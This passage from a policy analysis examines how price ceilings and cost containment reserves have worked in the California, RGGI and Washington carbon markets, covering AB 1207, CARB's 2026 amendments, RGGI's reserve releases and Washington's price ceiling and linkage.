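The Legislative Analyst's Office and the Senate committee both understood the rule to mean CARB would in practice buy offsets. Offsets currently cost less than allowances, so CARB could probably have afforded enough of them. Their quality is a more serious problem. Cullenward describes the offsets that companies use in California as low-quality, and an offset that pays for a cut that would have happened anyway does not compensate for extra emissions. Even the old rule therefore restored the cap only to the extent that the offsets represented real cuts.

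The legislature dropped the rule in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1207* (2025), known as AB 1207, keeps the ceiling and the unlimited sales but sends the money to a new California Climate Mitigation Fund. The law lists "direct rebates and investments to reduce household energy costs" as one use, including incentives for zero-emission vehicles and energy-efficient housing, but lawmakers can choose others. Those incentives could cut emissions, but the law doesn't require the state to count the tons or match them to the units sold, and lawmakers could spend all $237 million on rebates.

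The Senate committee's analysis defended the change, arguing that Californians would face high costs if the price reached the ceiling, so it was reasonable to use the revenue to help them directly. The analysis acknowledged that the outcome at the ceiling would differ significantly from the one under AB 398.

When CARB rewrote its regulation in 2026 to match, several commenters objected. One wrote that the program was becoming an "unconstrained revenue extraction tool" because drivers would pay more at the pump with no assurance of a matching environmental benefit. The Environmental Defense Fund, which had once objected that a safety valve destroys the cap, told CARB that the ton-for-ton rule had preserved the cap's integrity even with unlimited sales. The group argued that unlimited units would undermine the cap without that rule.

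The Environmental Defense Fund suggested two ways to combine rebates with emission cuts. CARB could favor rebates whose effect on emissions it could measure, such as those for electric cars, and then calculate how many tons of cuts were still needed. The group said this would be difficult, because CARB would have to estimate how many people would have bought the cars anyway. Alternatively, CARB could recommend that the legislature spend part of the money on offsets and return the rest to consumers. The group thought this would be easier, since CARB already has approved methods for offsets.

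At today's prices, the money looks sufficient for both offsets and rebates. If an offset cost as much as an allowance did in November 2026, offsetting one ton would take $32.88 of the $102.52 a company paid, leaving about $70 for rebates. But offsets would probably cost more in a shortage severe enough to push the price to the ceiling, so the rebates might be much smaller.

CARB made no changes. It replied that AB 1207 had created the fund, that the legislature would decide how to spend the money, and that the new text followed that direction. This explains why CARB could not keep the old rule by itself, but not why it could not recommend a split to the legislature, as the Environmental Defense Fund had asked.

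AB 1207 also made the cap stricter in one respect. Companies may cover up to 6% of their emissions with offsets, which used to come on top of the allowances. Now CARB must remove one allowance from the next year's budget for every offset that companies use. In ordinary years, capped emissions would therefore stay within the total even if every offset were worthless. But the same law ended the duty to back extra allowances sold at the price ceiling with emission cuts.

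### The 2026 amendments

CARB's board approved a broader set of amendments in late May 2026. The state's Office of Administrative Law then approved them, and they took effect on September 1, according to CARB's *California Cap on Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Market-Based Compliance Mechanisms Regulation* (2026). Three of them directly affect the limit and the reserve.

CARB raised the threshold for offering reserve sales from 60% to 80% of the Tier 1 price to save administrative work. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that this would make the reserve slower to respond just as the cap was tightening. The effect is likely to be small, because companies can still buy every September and have never wanted to buy at the lower threshold. The change could matter if the price jumped from below $52 to above $65 within a few months, since companies might then have to wait for another auction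 before CARB offered a sale.

CARB is adding 1% of the allowance budgets for 2031–2045, or about 13.7 million allowances, to Tier 1 of its reserve. Under the regulation, CARB moves them in 2026, so companies could buy them years before the budgets they came from take effect. This is the borrowing from future years that Murray and colleagues described. The International Emissions Trading Association, a business group, wanted CARB to take allowances from the 2027–2030 budgets as well. CARB declined, noting that it had never held a reserve sale and that reserve allowances do not expire.

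CARB announced that it removed 118 million allowances from the 2027–2030 budgets, which makes the cap fall by 11% a year. In total, it is removing more than a billion allowances through 2045, according to its *Updated Informative Digest*.

The removal for this decade may be temporary. In April 2026 CARB added a provision that creates 118.3 million new allowances, the same number it was removing, for factories that invest in cutting their emissions. According to CARB's *Notice of Public Availability of Modified Text and Availability of Additional Documents* (2026), these allowances are in addition to the annual budgets, and CARB can hand them out from the 2028 to the 2035 budget year. Companies can use or sell them like any others.

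CARB argues that the allowances are still removed from the general market, because it will issue the new ones only if factories show that they have invested. Cullenward counters that there may be no net removal. That is correct for the 118 million if factories claim the whole amount, but not for the much larger cuts after 2030. The board has asked for a report before CARB issues any of the new allowances.

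The choice of budgets affects the total number of allowances more than the reserve does. CARB's 2024 economic analysis used a cap in line with cutting the state's emissions to 48% below 1990 levels by 2030. The 2026 rules use 40%, the legal minimum. According to figures Cullenward takes from CARB's staff report, the weaker target allows 4,125 million allowances over 2021–2045 instead of 3,793 million. The extra 332 million is more than the reserve and the ceiling stock combined, and companies can get these allowances without paying a trigger price.

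CARB left the ceiling and tier prices unchanged, although business groups asked for relief on those too. The California Council for Environmental and Economic Balance calculated that with 2.5% inflation, the ceiling would reach about $197 in 2035 and $406 in 2045. The Chamber of Commerce wanted prices to rise only with inflation. CARB replied that these comments were outside the scope of the amendments because it had not proposed changing the yearly increase.

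An independent refinery that makes more than a million barrels of gasoline a year can postpone its full surrender of allowances from November 2027 to November 2029. It must still cover every ton it emits, so the delay does not raise the total emissions allowed.

### Which limits remain

The rules now in force treat each source of permits differently.

| Source | Most that CARB can release | Effect on the total |
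|---|---|---|
| Reserve, with the 2026 addition | about 170 million | None: CARB took them from the caps |
| Ceiling stock | 77.7 million | None: they come from caps before 2021 |
| Offsets | 6% of a company's emissions | None: CARB cuts the next budget to match |
| Allowances for factories that invest | 118.3 million | Raises it by a known maximum |
| Price ceiling units | No limit | Raises it by an unknown amount |

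The reserve and the ceiling stock both meet the test of a strict cap, even though companies would buy allowances from the stock at the ceiling price. The allowances for factories work like a reserve outside the cap, except that investment, rather than a high price, triggers their release.

California's price ceiling units are no longer backed by emission cuts, because AB 1207 ended CARB's duty to offset each ton they allow. CARB had that duty under AB 398, although the backing could still have fallen short if the money had run out or the offsets had been poor.

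CARB could not create any units until companies had bought all of the roughly 248 million allowances in the reserve and the ceiling stock. That is more than two and a half years' worth of the 2031–2045 budgets, which average about 91 million a year. Companies would probably use most of their saved allowances as well. CARB is very unlikely to reach that point with allowances at $32.88, but it becomes more likely as the caps fall and companies' savings shrink.

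If two auctions in a row settle above the Tier 1 price, CARB must report to the legislature on whether the price could reach the ceiling and stay there for several auctions. With that warning, lawmakers could restore the ton-for-ton rule before CARB sold any ceiling units. But they would be deciding when allowances already cost more than $65 and voters had the most reason to want the rebates.

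## What happened when RGGI opened its reserve?

RGGI has sold about 50 million allowances from its reserve, while California has never sold any from its own. RGGI has opened the reserve at eight auctions since 2014, and buyers bought everything in it at six of them. Each sale adds to the cap unless the states lower a later cap to match.

### Inside one auction

RGGI auctions allowances every quarter. Power companies, traders and environmental groups can submit sealed bids, each with a price and a quantity. The auctioneer fills the highest bids first, and all the winners pay the same price. RGGI's *CO2 Allowance Auctions Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains with an example how the cost containment reserve (CCR) works in these auctions.

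Suppose the states offer 100,000 allowances, the trigger price is $13.00 and the reserve holds 50,000. Bids of $13.70 and above take all 100,000. The highest remaining bid is $13.50, which is above the trigger, so the reserve opens. It fills the remaining bids from the highest down to the trigger price, which uses 48,000 allowances. Every winner pays $13.00, whereas the price without the reserve would have been $13.50. The 2,000 unsold reserve allowances stay available for the rest of the calendar year and then lapse. A new reserve becomes available in January.

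If the reserve had held only 20,000 allowances, it would have run out partway through the bids at $13.30, and everybody would have paid $13.30.

Potomac Economics' *Market Monitor Report for Auction 71* (2026) describes the auction of March 2026. RGGI pays the company to watch the market for manipulation. The states offered about 18.2 million allowances, and 52 bidders asked for 3.3 times as many. At prices above the $18.22 trigger, bidders wanted more allowances than the states had offered, so the reserve opened and sold all of its 7.8 million allowances. This increased the auction's supply by 43%, but the price still settled at $24.99, 37% above the trigger.

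The reserve was also small relative to demand. Bidders offered $24.28 or more for about 30 million allowances, half of the quantity they wanted. The states would have needed a reserve of about 12 million allowances just to bring the price down to $24.28, and a larger one to reach $18.22.

Firms that buy mainly to cover their own emissions took 57% of the allowances in that auction. Unlike California, RGGI lets investors buy reserve allowances, which are the same as any others and can be held for years.

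### Eight releases

The table lists every release and the share of that year's reserve that buyers took. Most of the triggers and quantities come from Potomac Economics' *Annual Report on the Market for RGGI CO2 Allowances* (2025).

| Auction | Trigger price | Reserve allowances sold | Clearing price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | $4.00 | 5.0 million (all) | $4.00 |
| September 2015 | $6.00 | 10.0 million (all) | $6.02 |
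| December 2021 | $13.00 | 3.9 million (about a third) | $13.00 |
| December 2023 | $14.88 | 5.6 million (about half) | $14.88 |
| March 2024 | $15.92 | 8.4 million (all) | $16.00 |
| March 2025 | $17.03 | 8.1 million (all) | $19.76 |
| March 2026 | $18.22 | 7.85 million (all) | $24.99 |
| September 2026 | $18.22 | 1.15 million (all) | $37.65 |

The September 2026 release came from Virginia, which rejoined RGGI in July and brought a small reserve of its own. RGGI releases reserve allowances whenever the price would otherwise exceed the trigger. The price still reached $37.65, above the trigger, so all of Virginia's reserve allowances must have sold.

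The reserve opened in March 2014, in the first auction where it was available. The states had just cut the cap, and they offered 18.5 million allowances, down from 38.3 million in the previous auction, according to Breaking Energy's *RGGI Releases Results of First Carbon Auction Under New Cap* (2014). The trigger price then rose to $10.77 by 2020, and no auction between 2016 and 2020 reached it.

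From 2021 the states set the reserve at 10% of each year's cap and raised the trigger price by 7% a year. In 2021 and 2023 the reserve worked as a ceiling, holding the price exactly at the trigger with allowances left over. Since 2024 it has sold out in the first auction of every year, because buyers who expect higher prices later have good reason to buy early. The clearing price in those March auctions was less than 1% above the trigger in 2024, 16% above it in 2025 and 37% above it in 2026. The reserve shrank along with the cap while demand for allowances grew.

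Since 2021, most RGGI states have also had an opposite device, the emissions containment reserve, which withholds up to 10% of a year's allowances when the price falls below a lower trigger. That trigger was $8.41 in 2026. No auction has come close to activating this reserve, so in practice the two devices have only added allowances.

### The price after the reserve ran out

No allowances were left in the 2026 reserve to limit the next price spike. In late April, Virginia's governor approved a budget amendment returning the state to RGGI, and on April 29 RGGI announced that Virginia would rejoin on July 1. According to Xpansiv's *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) Quarterly Market Report* (2026), written by a broker, most traders had expected Virginia to wait until January 2027. Virginia's power plants were likely to need more allowances for the rest of 2026 than the state would issue.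 On May 4, the price of futures for December delivery, which are contracts to deliver allowances that month, reached $55.65.

Virginia's timing may not explain the whole rise. Bill Shobe, a University of Virginia professor who sits on the state's Air Pollution Control Board, thought a six-month difference was unlikely to raise prices drastically, given how many allowances firms had banked, Argus Media reported. Prices had also started rising before the announcement. OPIS, a price-reporting service, recorded increases totaling about $8 over three trading days between April 23 and April 27, when a broker already thought the market might be short of allowances for 2026.

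The states responded on May 8 with a short statement. RGGI (2026) estimated that about 60 million allowances were in circulation beyond what firms needed for their emissions so far, and said that a sustained period of high auction prices "may require renewed consideration of improvements" to the programme. The statement committed the states to nothing, but futures fell to $37.00, a drop of 20% over the week according to Carbon Pulse's *RGGI Market* (2026). Prices then climbed back to about $45 before the June auction, because traders concluded that the states had few ways to lower prices in 2026.

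The June auction cleared at $35.00, a record but well below the futures price, and *A Goldilocks moment for RGGI?* (Aton, 2026) reported that many supporters of the programme were relieved. The states sold 18.3 million allowances. Bids above the trigger price again exceeded the allowances on offer, but the states had no reserve to add. In the auction results, RGGI (2026) announced that the states would begin considering "further targeted measures" to keep electricity affordable. According to cCarbon's *Updated RGGI Third Program Review Demand Supply Outlook* (2026), the states also added 5.7 million allowances to the year's last two auctions from set-aside accounts, which hold allowances that states normally distribute through their own programmes instead of auctioning.

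The price rose again in September to $37.65, 51% above the March price and more than double the trigger, even though the auction included Virginia's allowances. Courtin, Goodman and Brindle (2026), in *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion*, noted that no earlier RGGI auction had raised as much money. No reserve allowances remained for the year's last auction, scheduled for December 2.

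How tight the market is depends on how many spare allowances are for sale. Xpansiv estimated the bank at 44 million at the end of 2026, including Virginia, and subtracted 13 million that power companies would keep as a safety margin. Firms had also bought allowances to cover electricity they had already agreed to sell in 2027, and investors might hold as many as 30 million. Investors will sell at the right price, but their allowances do not cap the price as a reserve does, because investors choose the price at which they sell.

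*System Dynamics Analysis on the Rising Prices of RGGI Emissions Allowances*, by Jang, Seo and Oh, connects the rise in RGGI prices up to December 2025 with the depletion of such buffers. Potomac Economics reported in 2025 that traders expected larger price swings in the months after the reserve sold out that March, judging by what they paid for options. They expected smaller swings once the states had announced bigger reserves from 2027. But a presidential order against state climate laws in April 2025 briefly pushed the price down from $23 to $16.50, so the empty reserve was only one possible cause of the larger expected swings.

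### Did later cap cuts take the extra tons back?

Buyers either use an allowance from the reserve to cover a ton of emissions or bank it for later. RGGI's states have cut later caps three times to reduce the number of banked allowances. In principle, these cuts, called adjustments for banked allowances, can cancel out a reserve sale.

The first two adjustments removed about 140 million allowances between 2014 and 2020. That amount matched a surplus firms had built up by the end of 2013, before the reserve existed, so the adjustments were unrelated to reserve sales.

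The third adjustment did cover some of the reserve allowances. After power companies had handed in allowances for their 2018–2020 emissions, about 95.5 million remained in private hands. The states decided to cut the caps for 2021–2025 by the same total, 19.1 million a year. Potomac Economics confirms that the 15 million reserve allowances sold in 2014 and 2015 had enlarged this surplus. If power plants would have emitted the same amount without the reserve, the surplus would have been 80.5 million and the cut 15 million smaller, so the states recovered every extra ton.

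They fell somewhat short of that for two reasons. First, if the extra allowances lowered the price in 2014 and 2015, plants may have emitted a little more, and the adjustment could only remove allowances that firms still had. Second, Virginia left the programme at the end of 2023 and the states reduced the yearly cut to 14.7 million allowances, so the cuts totalled about 87 million instead of 95.5 million.

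This result resembles the make-good rule described earlier, but no rule required it. The states agreed on the adjustment in 2017, two years after the last of those allowances sold, and finished it in 2025.

The adjustment also tightened the market, but reserve sales offset part of the reduction. While the states were removing 87 million allowances, they sold 26 million from the reserve, about 30% as many. The table shows this for the two latest complete years, in millions of tons.

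| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced cap | 84 | 81 |
| Cut for banked allowances | −15 | −15 |
| Reserve sales | +8 | +8 |
| Allowances available for the year | 78 | 75 |
| Emissions | 82 | 86 |
| Shortfall, covered from the bank | 4 | 11 |

In 2025, emissions exceeded even the cap as announced, before it was cut. Potomac Economics estimates that the bank fell by 14 million allowances that year, from 62 million to 48 million. That drop is slightly larger than the shortfall in the table, probably because states did not distribute every allowance.

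Firms bought 26 million allowances from the reserve in 2021–2025 and still held 48 million allowances at the end of 2025. If emissions had been the same without the reserve sales, firms would have held only 22 million. In that sense, firms had not yet emitted most of the extra tons, and will do so as the cap falls.

The states have no plan to take these allowances back, and under the new rules RGGI makes no further cuts for banked allowances. Including the 2026 sales, the states have sold 35 million reserve allowances since the third adjustment was fixed, equal to half of the ten-state cap for 2027. Unless the states decide to take them back at their next programme review, which they have promised to start by 2028, these releases will have raised the limit permanently.

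### The rules from 2027

The states' latest programme review, finished in July 2025, lowered the cap and enlarged the reserve. For the ten states that took part, the 2027 cap falls from 75.7 million tons under the old rules to 69.8 million. The cap then drops by about 8.5 million tons a year until 2033 and reaches 9.0 million in 2037.

Two fixed blocks of about 11.75 million allowances each per year replace the reserve set at 10% of the cap. In 2027, Tier 1 opens at $19.50 and Tier 2 at $29.25, and both prices then rise by 7% a year. Tier 2 opens only if bids above its trigger price exceed the ordinary allowances and Tier 1 combined.

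The next table shows the most allowances the ten states can issue each year, in millions. The old-rules column assumes that the old cap would have fallen evenly to its 2030 level and that its 10% reserve would have sold out.

| Year | Base cap | With Tier 1 | With both tiers | Old rules, with full reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 69.8 | 81.6 | 93.3 | 83.3 |
| 2028 | 61.3 | 73.0 | 84.8 | 80.2 |
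| 2029 | 52.7 | 64.5 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| 2030 | 44.2 | 55.9 | 67.7 | 74.0 |
| 2037 | 9.0 | 20.8 | 32.5 | – |

If both tiers sell out in 2027, the states will issue 10 million more allowances than the maximum under the old rules, and about 7 million more than their power plants needed to cover 2025 emissions. The cap would not force any cuts that year, and firms would bank the difference. If only Tier 1 sells out, the states will issue 81.6 million allowances, almost exactly the announced cap for 2025. The new rules become stricter than the old ones only from 2029.

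The states' headline target also depends on the reserve. The base cap for 2037 is 89% below the 2025 cap, but RGGI calculates that the reduction is 74% if Tier 1 sells out every year and 60% if both tiers do. By 2037 the reserve would be more than two and a half times the base cap, whereas Murray and colleagues had suggested a reserve of 10–20% of the annual cap. From 2027 to 2037, the base caps add up to about 360 million allowances, and the two tiers could add 258 million more.

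Both triggers are below the September 2026 price of $37.65. If the price stayed there, Tier 2 would open every year through 2030 and Tier 1 every year through 2036. Traders also expected high prices. In July, Xpansiv listed December 2027 futures at about $41, only $3 less than December 2026 futures.

But selling more allowances lowers the price, so today's price does not show that both tiers will empty. The June 2026 auction gives a rough test. Bidders asked for about 44 million allowances, half of them at $30.16 or more. If the states had also offered a Tier 1 of 11.75 million, they would have had 30 million allowances to sell but bids for only about 22 million at or above $30.16. Tier 2 would almost certainly have stayed closed, and the price would have settled between the two triggers. This test assumes that a larger reserve would not have changed the bids, and it leaves out the extra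 demand from Virginia.

Xpansiv reached a similar view. In the scenario it considered most reasonable, Tier 1 would sell out every year from 2027 to 2037, and Tier 2 would have to sell out from 2029 to slow the depletion of the bank. It expected the bank to be empty by 2029 unless emissions declined significantly.

If the ten states' emissions stay at 86 million tons a year and firms start 2027 with 50 million banked allowances, which is Xpansiv's estimate without Virginia, the bank would run out during 2029 with no reserve sales. If both reserve tiers sold out every year, the bank would last until the end of 2031, about two years longer, and emissions from 2027 through 2031 could be about 118 million tons higher.

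The states must write these rules into their own regulations by January 1, 2027. New York finished first, according to Courtin (2026), in *States are moving forward to strengthen the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative*. Connecticut's legislative committee approved its version on November 24, according to Newsroom America's *Lamont, Cimino Applaud Legislative Approval of Updated RGGI Rules* (2026).

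### What Virginia changes

These figures leave out Virginia because it was not a member during the states' review. It has agreed to align its programme with the new rules by January 2027, which will increase both the cap and the reserve.

Virginia's budget for the second half of 2026 is 11.48 million allowances, or about 23 million a year. That is 29% of the other ten states' 2026 cap. If Virginia's cap and reserve stay in the same proportion to the other states' in 2027, the eleven-state cap will be about 90 million. If both reserve tiers sell out, the total will be about 121 million.

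In *With Tax Now $35 Per Ton, Are RGGI Rebates on the Way?*, Haner (2026), who opposes the programme, puts Virginia's emissions at up to 29 million tons a year. With the other states' 86 million, the total is at most 115 million tons. If both tiers sold out, there would still be more allowances than the plants need in 2027, but the surplus would be about 5% instead of 8%. Virginia also makes buyers more likely to reach Tier 2, because it adds more to demand than to the ordinary supply of allowances.

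### Did the reserve work?

Critics of RGGI's costs argue that the reserve has failed. In September, *RGGI Auction Clearing Price Results* (2026), on Watts Up With That?, a blog that disputes mainstream climate science, said the states' cost-containment tools "can no longer do the job they were designed to do". *March RGGI Carbon Tax Jumped 26% in One Year* (2026), from Bacon's Rebellion, said the price had risen from $7.60 to $24.99 in five years and would approach $60 by March 2031 at that rate.

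Environmental groups have complained about the quantity of allowances instead. When the reserve opened in December 2021, the Acadia Center, which campaigns for clean energy in the Northeast, objected that the release was "undermining the program's environmental integrity" (Acadia Center's *RGGI auction sets new highs, demonstrates need for climate and justice reforms*). Canary Media's *Is it time to rethink the Northeast's cap-and-trade system?* reported that RGGI no longer cuts emissions as effectively as it once did.

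Defenders point to the lower cap and the added protection for customers. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, said the updated rules would preserve affordability protections and the rebates that RGGI pays for. Courtin, of the Environmental Defense Fund, said the 2027 changes would strengthen both the cuts in pollution and the benefits of investment.

The reserve held the price at the trigger, or within a few cents of it, in the first five releases. It also lowered the price in the March auctions of 2025 and 2026, since without it the states would have sold fewer allowances to the same bidders, but the price still ended well above the trigger. The published results aren't enough to calculate the size of the reduction, because they give the middle and the extremes of the bids but not the full list.

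A later price rise also does not prove that the reserve had been holding the price down. Firms can bank allowances, so if they had expected $35 in June 2026, they would have paid more than $24.99 in March. Most of the jump therefore came from news that arrived between the two auctions, such as Virginia's early return. In 2025, the price barely moved after the reserve emptied, going from $19.76 in March to $19.63 in June. In 2024, it rose from $16.00 to $25.75 by September, then fell to $20.05 in December with no allowances released from the reserve.

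The effect on quantity is easier to measure. The reserve has added 50 million allowances to the announced caps since 2014. The states later recovered most of the first 15 million and have no plan to recover the other 35 million. Selling the extra allowances also raised money, including about $196 million in March 2026, but RGGI does not require the states to match the extra tons with cuts elsewhere. Many states spend the money on energy efficiency, which reduces demand for electricity. But under a cap, a power plant that burns less fuel frees an allowance that another plant can use, so this spending lowers total emissions only if some allowances are never used.

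The Acadia Center is therefore right about the total, but the first releases were small, and the states still kept emissions within the announced cap plus the bank. Its objection will matter more from 2027, when the reserve can add a third to the cap, and more still later, when it can more than double it. Critics of the program's cost are right that the 2026 reserve was too small to hold the price at the trigger. To do that, the states would have had to sell more allowances, each of which would have raised the limit on emissions.

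## What happened in other markets that reached their ceiling or reserve?

Washington State copied most of California's design when it opened its carbon market in 2023, including a two-tier reserve with a hard ceiling above it. California has never sold a reserve allowance, but Washington had sold 18.1 million by May 2026, nearly all it had originally set aside for the years to 2030. New Zealand's reserve sold out two years running. Earlier, New Zealand had let companies pay a fixed fee for each ton. Germany sold permits for fuels at a fixed price without limiting the number. The European Union's second carbon market, which has not opened yet, has a price trigger in its rules.

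### Washington's seven reserve sales

Washington's market covers about 150 companies that produce around 70% of the state's emissions, according to ICAP's *USA*, a profile of the programme. The Department of Ecology, which runs the market, filled its Allowance Price Containment Reserve (APCR) with about 18.6 million allowances, 5% of the 2023–2030 allowance budgets, so the reserve is inside the cap. Only companies that must surrender allowances can buy from it, and they cannot resell what they buy. Ecology offers a reserve sale after any quarterly auction that settles at or above the Tier 1 price, and another each autumn before the November 1 compliance deadline.

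The table is based on Washington Department of Ecology reports, from the *Public Proceeds Report* (2023) to the *APCR Auction #7 May 2026 Public Proceeds Report* (2026). The November 2025 quantity is inferred from the balance left in the reserve afterwards.

| Sale | Price | Allowances sold |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023, Tier 1 | $51.90 | 527,000 |
| August 2023, Tier 2 | $66.68 | 527,000 |
| November 2023 | $51.90 | 5,000,000 |
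| October 2024 | $56.16 | 1,022,000 of 2,982,000 offered |
| October 2025 | $60.43 | 3,641,333 |
| November 2025 | $60.43 | about 3,641,000 |
| February 2026 | $60.43 | 3,641,334 |
| May 2026 | $65.26 | 129,262 |

Washington's trigger for reserve sales is automatic, but officials decided how much to release and at which price. At the first sale, they offered half the allowances at Tier 2. For the second, they offered more allowances, all at the lower Tier 1 price. Washington Department of Ecology's *Changes to APCR Allowance Schedule* (2023) then made Tier 1 pricing the rule until Washington's market links with California's, and set out a plan to release 15 million of the reserve's allowances in 2023 and 2024. The total number of allowances stayed fixed, so these choices moved allowances between years and lowered their price without raising the cap.

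Prices dropped soon after that announcement. The first three quarterly auctions of 2024 settled between $25.76 and $29.92, ahead of a November vote on whether to repeal the programme. Ecology still had to hold its autumn sale, at $56.16. Companies bought about a third of the allowances at roughly 41% above the futures price, and traders debated why anybody had bought, according to Carbon Pulse's *Washington's APCR auction of 2024 sells one-third of permits at 41% premium* (2024).

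The programme survived the vote, and prices began to recover, with the last auction of 2024 settling at $40.26. Companies then bought 10.9 million reserve allowances between October 2025 and February 2026. The reserve did not hold the auction price at the $60.43 trigger. The September 2025 auction settled at $64.30, and the December auction settled at $70.86 even though companies had bought about 7.3 million reserve allowances in October and November. At the February sale, companies asked for 7.2 times the number of allowances on offer, according to the Washington Department of Ecology's *APCR Auction #6 February 2026 Summary Report* (2026). That ratio probably overstates their needs, since the allowances sold for $10.43 less than those at the December auction.

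Unlike California's companies, Washington's had no allowances saved from earlier years. Murray and colleagues expected borrowing from later years to help with this kind of early shortage.

Some of Washington's reserve allowances came from later years. ICAP gives a cap of 63 million tons for 2023, falling to 49 million in 2026, or roughly 224 million over the four years. Five percent of that is about 11 million allowances. Companies bought 18.1 million, so around 7 million came out of the 2027–2030 budgets. The total for 2023–2030 did not change, but emissions can be higher in the early years and must then be lower later.

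### Why the March 2026 auction settled at exactly $65.26

Washington's Tier 1 price rose to $65.26 for 2026, and the March auction settled at exactly that price. The Department of Ecology's *Auction #13 March 2026 Summary Report* (2026) records the match but does not explain it.

RGGI's price can stop exactly at its trigger because RGGI adds reserve allowances to the auction itself. Washington's rules do not force such a result, because the state sells its reserve allowances about two months after the auction. No extra supply entered the March auction, so the price must have come from the bids. Bidders wanted 1.76 times the 5.3 million allowances on offer, and the lowest winning bid was $65.26.

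Companies had two likely reasons to bid $65.26. A settlement at the Tier 1 price is enough to open a reserve sale, so this was the lowest bid that could help open one. A company that expected to buy from the reserve at $65.26 also had no reason to pay more at the auction. Companies with emissions to cover bought 87% of the allowances, so these motives could have shaped the result. But the May sale offered only 129,262 allowances, about 2% of the quantity in the March auction, and companies could work that out in advance from the published schedule. The reserve was probably too small by then to explain the bids on its own. Companies may have chosen the trigger price simply because every bidder knew it.

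The three governments had published a draft agreement to link their markets about a week earlier. The Environmental Defense Fund's post *Washington state's first Cap-and-Invest auction of the year shows growing confidence* (2026) suggested that this explained the fall from $70.86. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the price stopped at the trigger.

### Why the price fell to $39.50

The June auction settled at $64.56, just under the trigger, so Ecology held no reserve sale in August. On June 25, California, Québec and Washington signed the linkage agreement. The September auction settled at $39.50. Jones (2026), in *Washington Cap-and-Invest sees lowest prices in years following linkage agreement*, suggested that the signing had reassured companies that they could soon buy in a larger, cheaper market.

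Washington's compliance calendar supports this explanation. Each November, companies must cover only 30% of the previous year's emissions. Allowances for the rest of their 2023–2026 emissions aren't due until November 1, 2027, and the governments aim to have the link with California working by that month. Once the markets are linked, Washington companies can use California allowances, which cost $32.48 in August 2026 (Jones 2026, *California's latest cap-and-invest auction reflects growing market confidence and progress towards linkage*). Few companies would pay $65 for an allowance if they expected to be able to buy one for half that price before they needed it.

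The June auction had already shown that the shortage was temporary. Ecology sold current allowances for $64.56 and allowances dated 2029 for $30.00, according to the Washington Department of Ecology's *Auction #14 June 2026 Summary Report* (2026). Companies cannot use the 2029 allowances for the 2027 deadline, so buyers were paying more than twice as much for ones they could. The prospect of a link in time for the deadline removed most of that difference.

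The September price also gives a rough measure of buyers' confidence in the link. Ignoring interest, they would have paid about $32 if they had been certain of it, and they might still have paid about $65 if they had ruled it out. The actual price of $39.50 was 22% of the way from $32 to $65, as if buyers put the chance of a timely link at nearly 80%.

That estimate is probably too high, because Washington was also adding allowances. In April, Ecology announced that it would offer an extra 5.57 million allowances for 2023–2026 during 2027, and on June 11 it moved them forward to the December 2026 auction. The extra allowances would lower the price even without a link. But the price hardly moved at the June auction, which came after the April announcement, so the signing is the better explanation for most of the fall.

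The price fell by $25 between the June and September auctions, although no reserve allowances were sold in that time. Seven reserve sales had never lowered the price that much in a single quarter. A link gives companies access to another market's unused allowances, and California has many times more of these than Washington has in its whole reserve. Washington's companies may then emit more than Washington's cap, as long as companies elsewhere emit less.

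### A lower ceiling that nobody has used

The Washington Department of Ecology has never sold a price ceiling unit. It can sell them only just before the final deadline of a four-year compliance period, and only if the reserve is empty, so the first possible sale is in October 2027. Companies may then buy only enough units to cover their shortfall, and cannot resell them. Ecology's *2025 Annual Allowance Price Containment Reserve Tier Price* (2024) states that companies may bid more than the ceiling price at auctions. A company short of allowances for 2027 would have little reason to do so if it expected to buy units for less that October.

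Washington's price ceiling was $88.15 in 2024 and $94.85 in 2025. With the usual yearly increase, it would have reached about $102 in 2026. *Second Substitute House Bill 1975* (Washington State Legislature, 2025) fixed it at $80 for 2026 and 2027, about 22% lower. The law also deleted an instruction to set the ceiling high enough to encourage investment in further emission cuts. The Tier 2 price in 2026 was $83.84, above the new ceiling, but this had no practical effect because the Department of Ecology was selling only at Tier 1. From 2027, Ecology will set the Tier 2 price halfway between Tier 1 and the ceiling, and will again offer allowances at both tiers when prices are high enough.

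Washington kept its rule that the state must spend the money from ceiling units on emission cuts that match those units ton for ton. California dropped the same requirement five months later. The lower ceiling makes Washington's rule harder to meet. Companies would pay $80 per unit instead of $102, so the state would have less money to buy each ton of cuts, and more companies would buy units instead of cutting their own emissions.

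To make such sales less likely, the legislature ordered Ecology to put all the reserve allowances planned through 2040 on sale in 2027–2030. The Washington Department of Ecology's *Details related to planned implementation of House Bill 1975 (2025) Update* (2026) estimates that this adds 14.08 million allowances, almost 13 million of them from the 2031–2040 budgets. All of them could be on sale before the November 2027 deadline. If companies buy them all, Washington will have no reserve left for the 2030s. WSPA, a trade group for oil companies in the western states, told Ecology that releasing as many allowances as possible was probably the only way to avoid ceiling sales, and that even this might not work.

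The reserve had kept Washington within its announced total, but the same law raised that total. Annual budgets must now meet the state's 2030, 2040 and 2050 emission limits by December 31 of those years instead of January 1, so the cap falls more slowly. Ecology plans to put 5% of the extra allowances for 2023–2030, or about 1.08 million, in the reserve, which implies that the cap for those years will rise by about 21.6 million. That is more than the reserve has ever sold, and Ecology will release most of the extra allowances whatever the price is.

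### One ceiling for three governments

Washington announced in September 2026 that it had finished its rules for linking its carbon market with California's and Québec's (Washington Governor's Office, *Washington Governor Bob Ferguson and California Governor Gavin Newsom take next steps*, 2026). California and Québec still had to finish theirs, and the governments expect to link the markets in 2027. Companies in all three places will then trade allowances at a common price.

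Jacoby and Ellerman warned that a ceiling in one market would become a ceiling in any market joined to it. This could happen if Washington and California link their markets. Suppose the link begins with Washington's ceiling at $80 and California's at $102.52, and a shortage pushes the common price to $95. Washington companies could sell their ordinary allowances to Californians for $95, report that they are short, and buy ceiling units from Ecology for $80. These sales would lower the common price until it reached $80 or Washington's companies had covered all the emissions they could with ceiling units. Washington's cap is about 49 million tons a year, so the extra supply could be tens of millions of tons. If the price fell to $80, California's companies would pay that even though California's own rules would have let the price go to $95.

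The rule that a company may buy only the units it lacks does not prevent this, because a company can sell its allowances first. A stronger limit is that Ecology would sell units only once in each compliance period.

If Washington's partners do not adopt the $80 ceiling, the state's legislature has allowed the Department of Ecology to change Washington's ceiling to match theirs. The department may set the ceiling below $80 only if its director decides that a link with another carbon market requires it.

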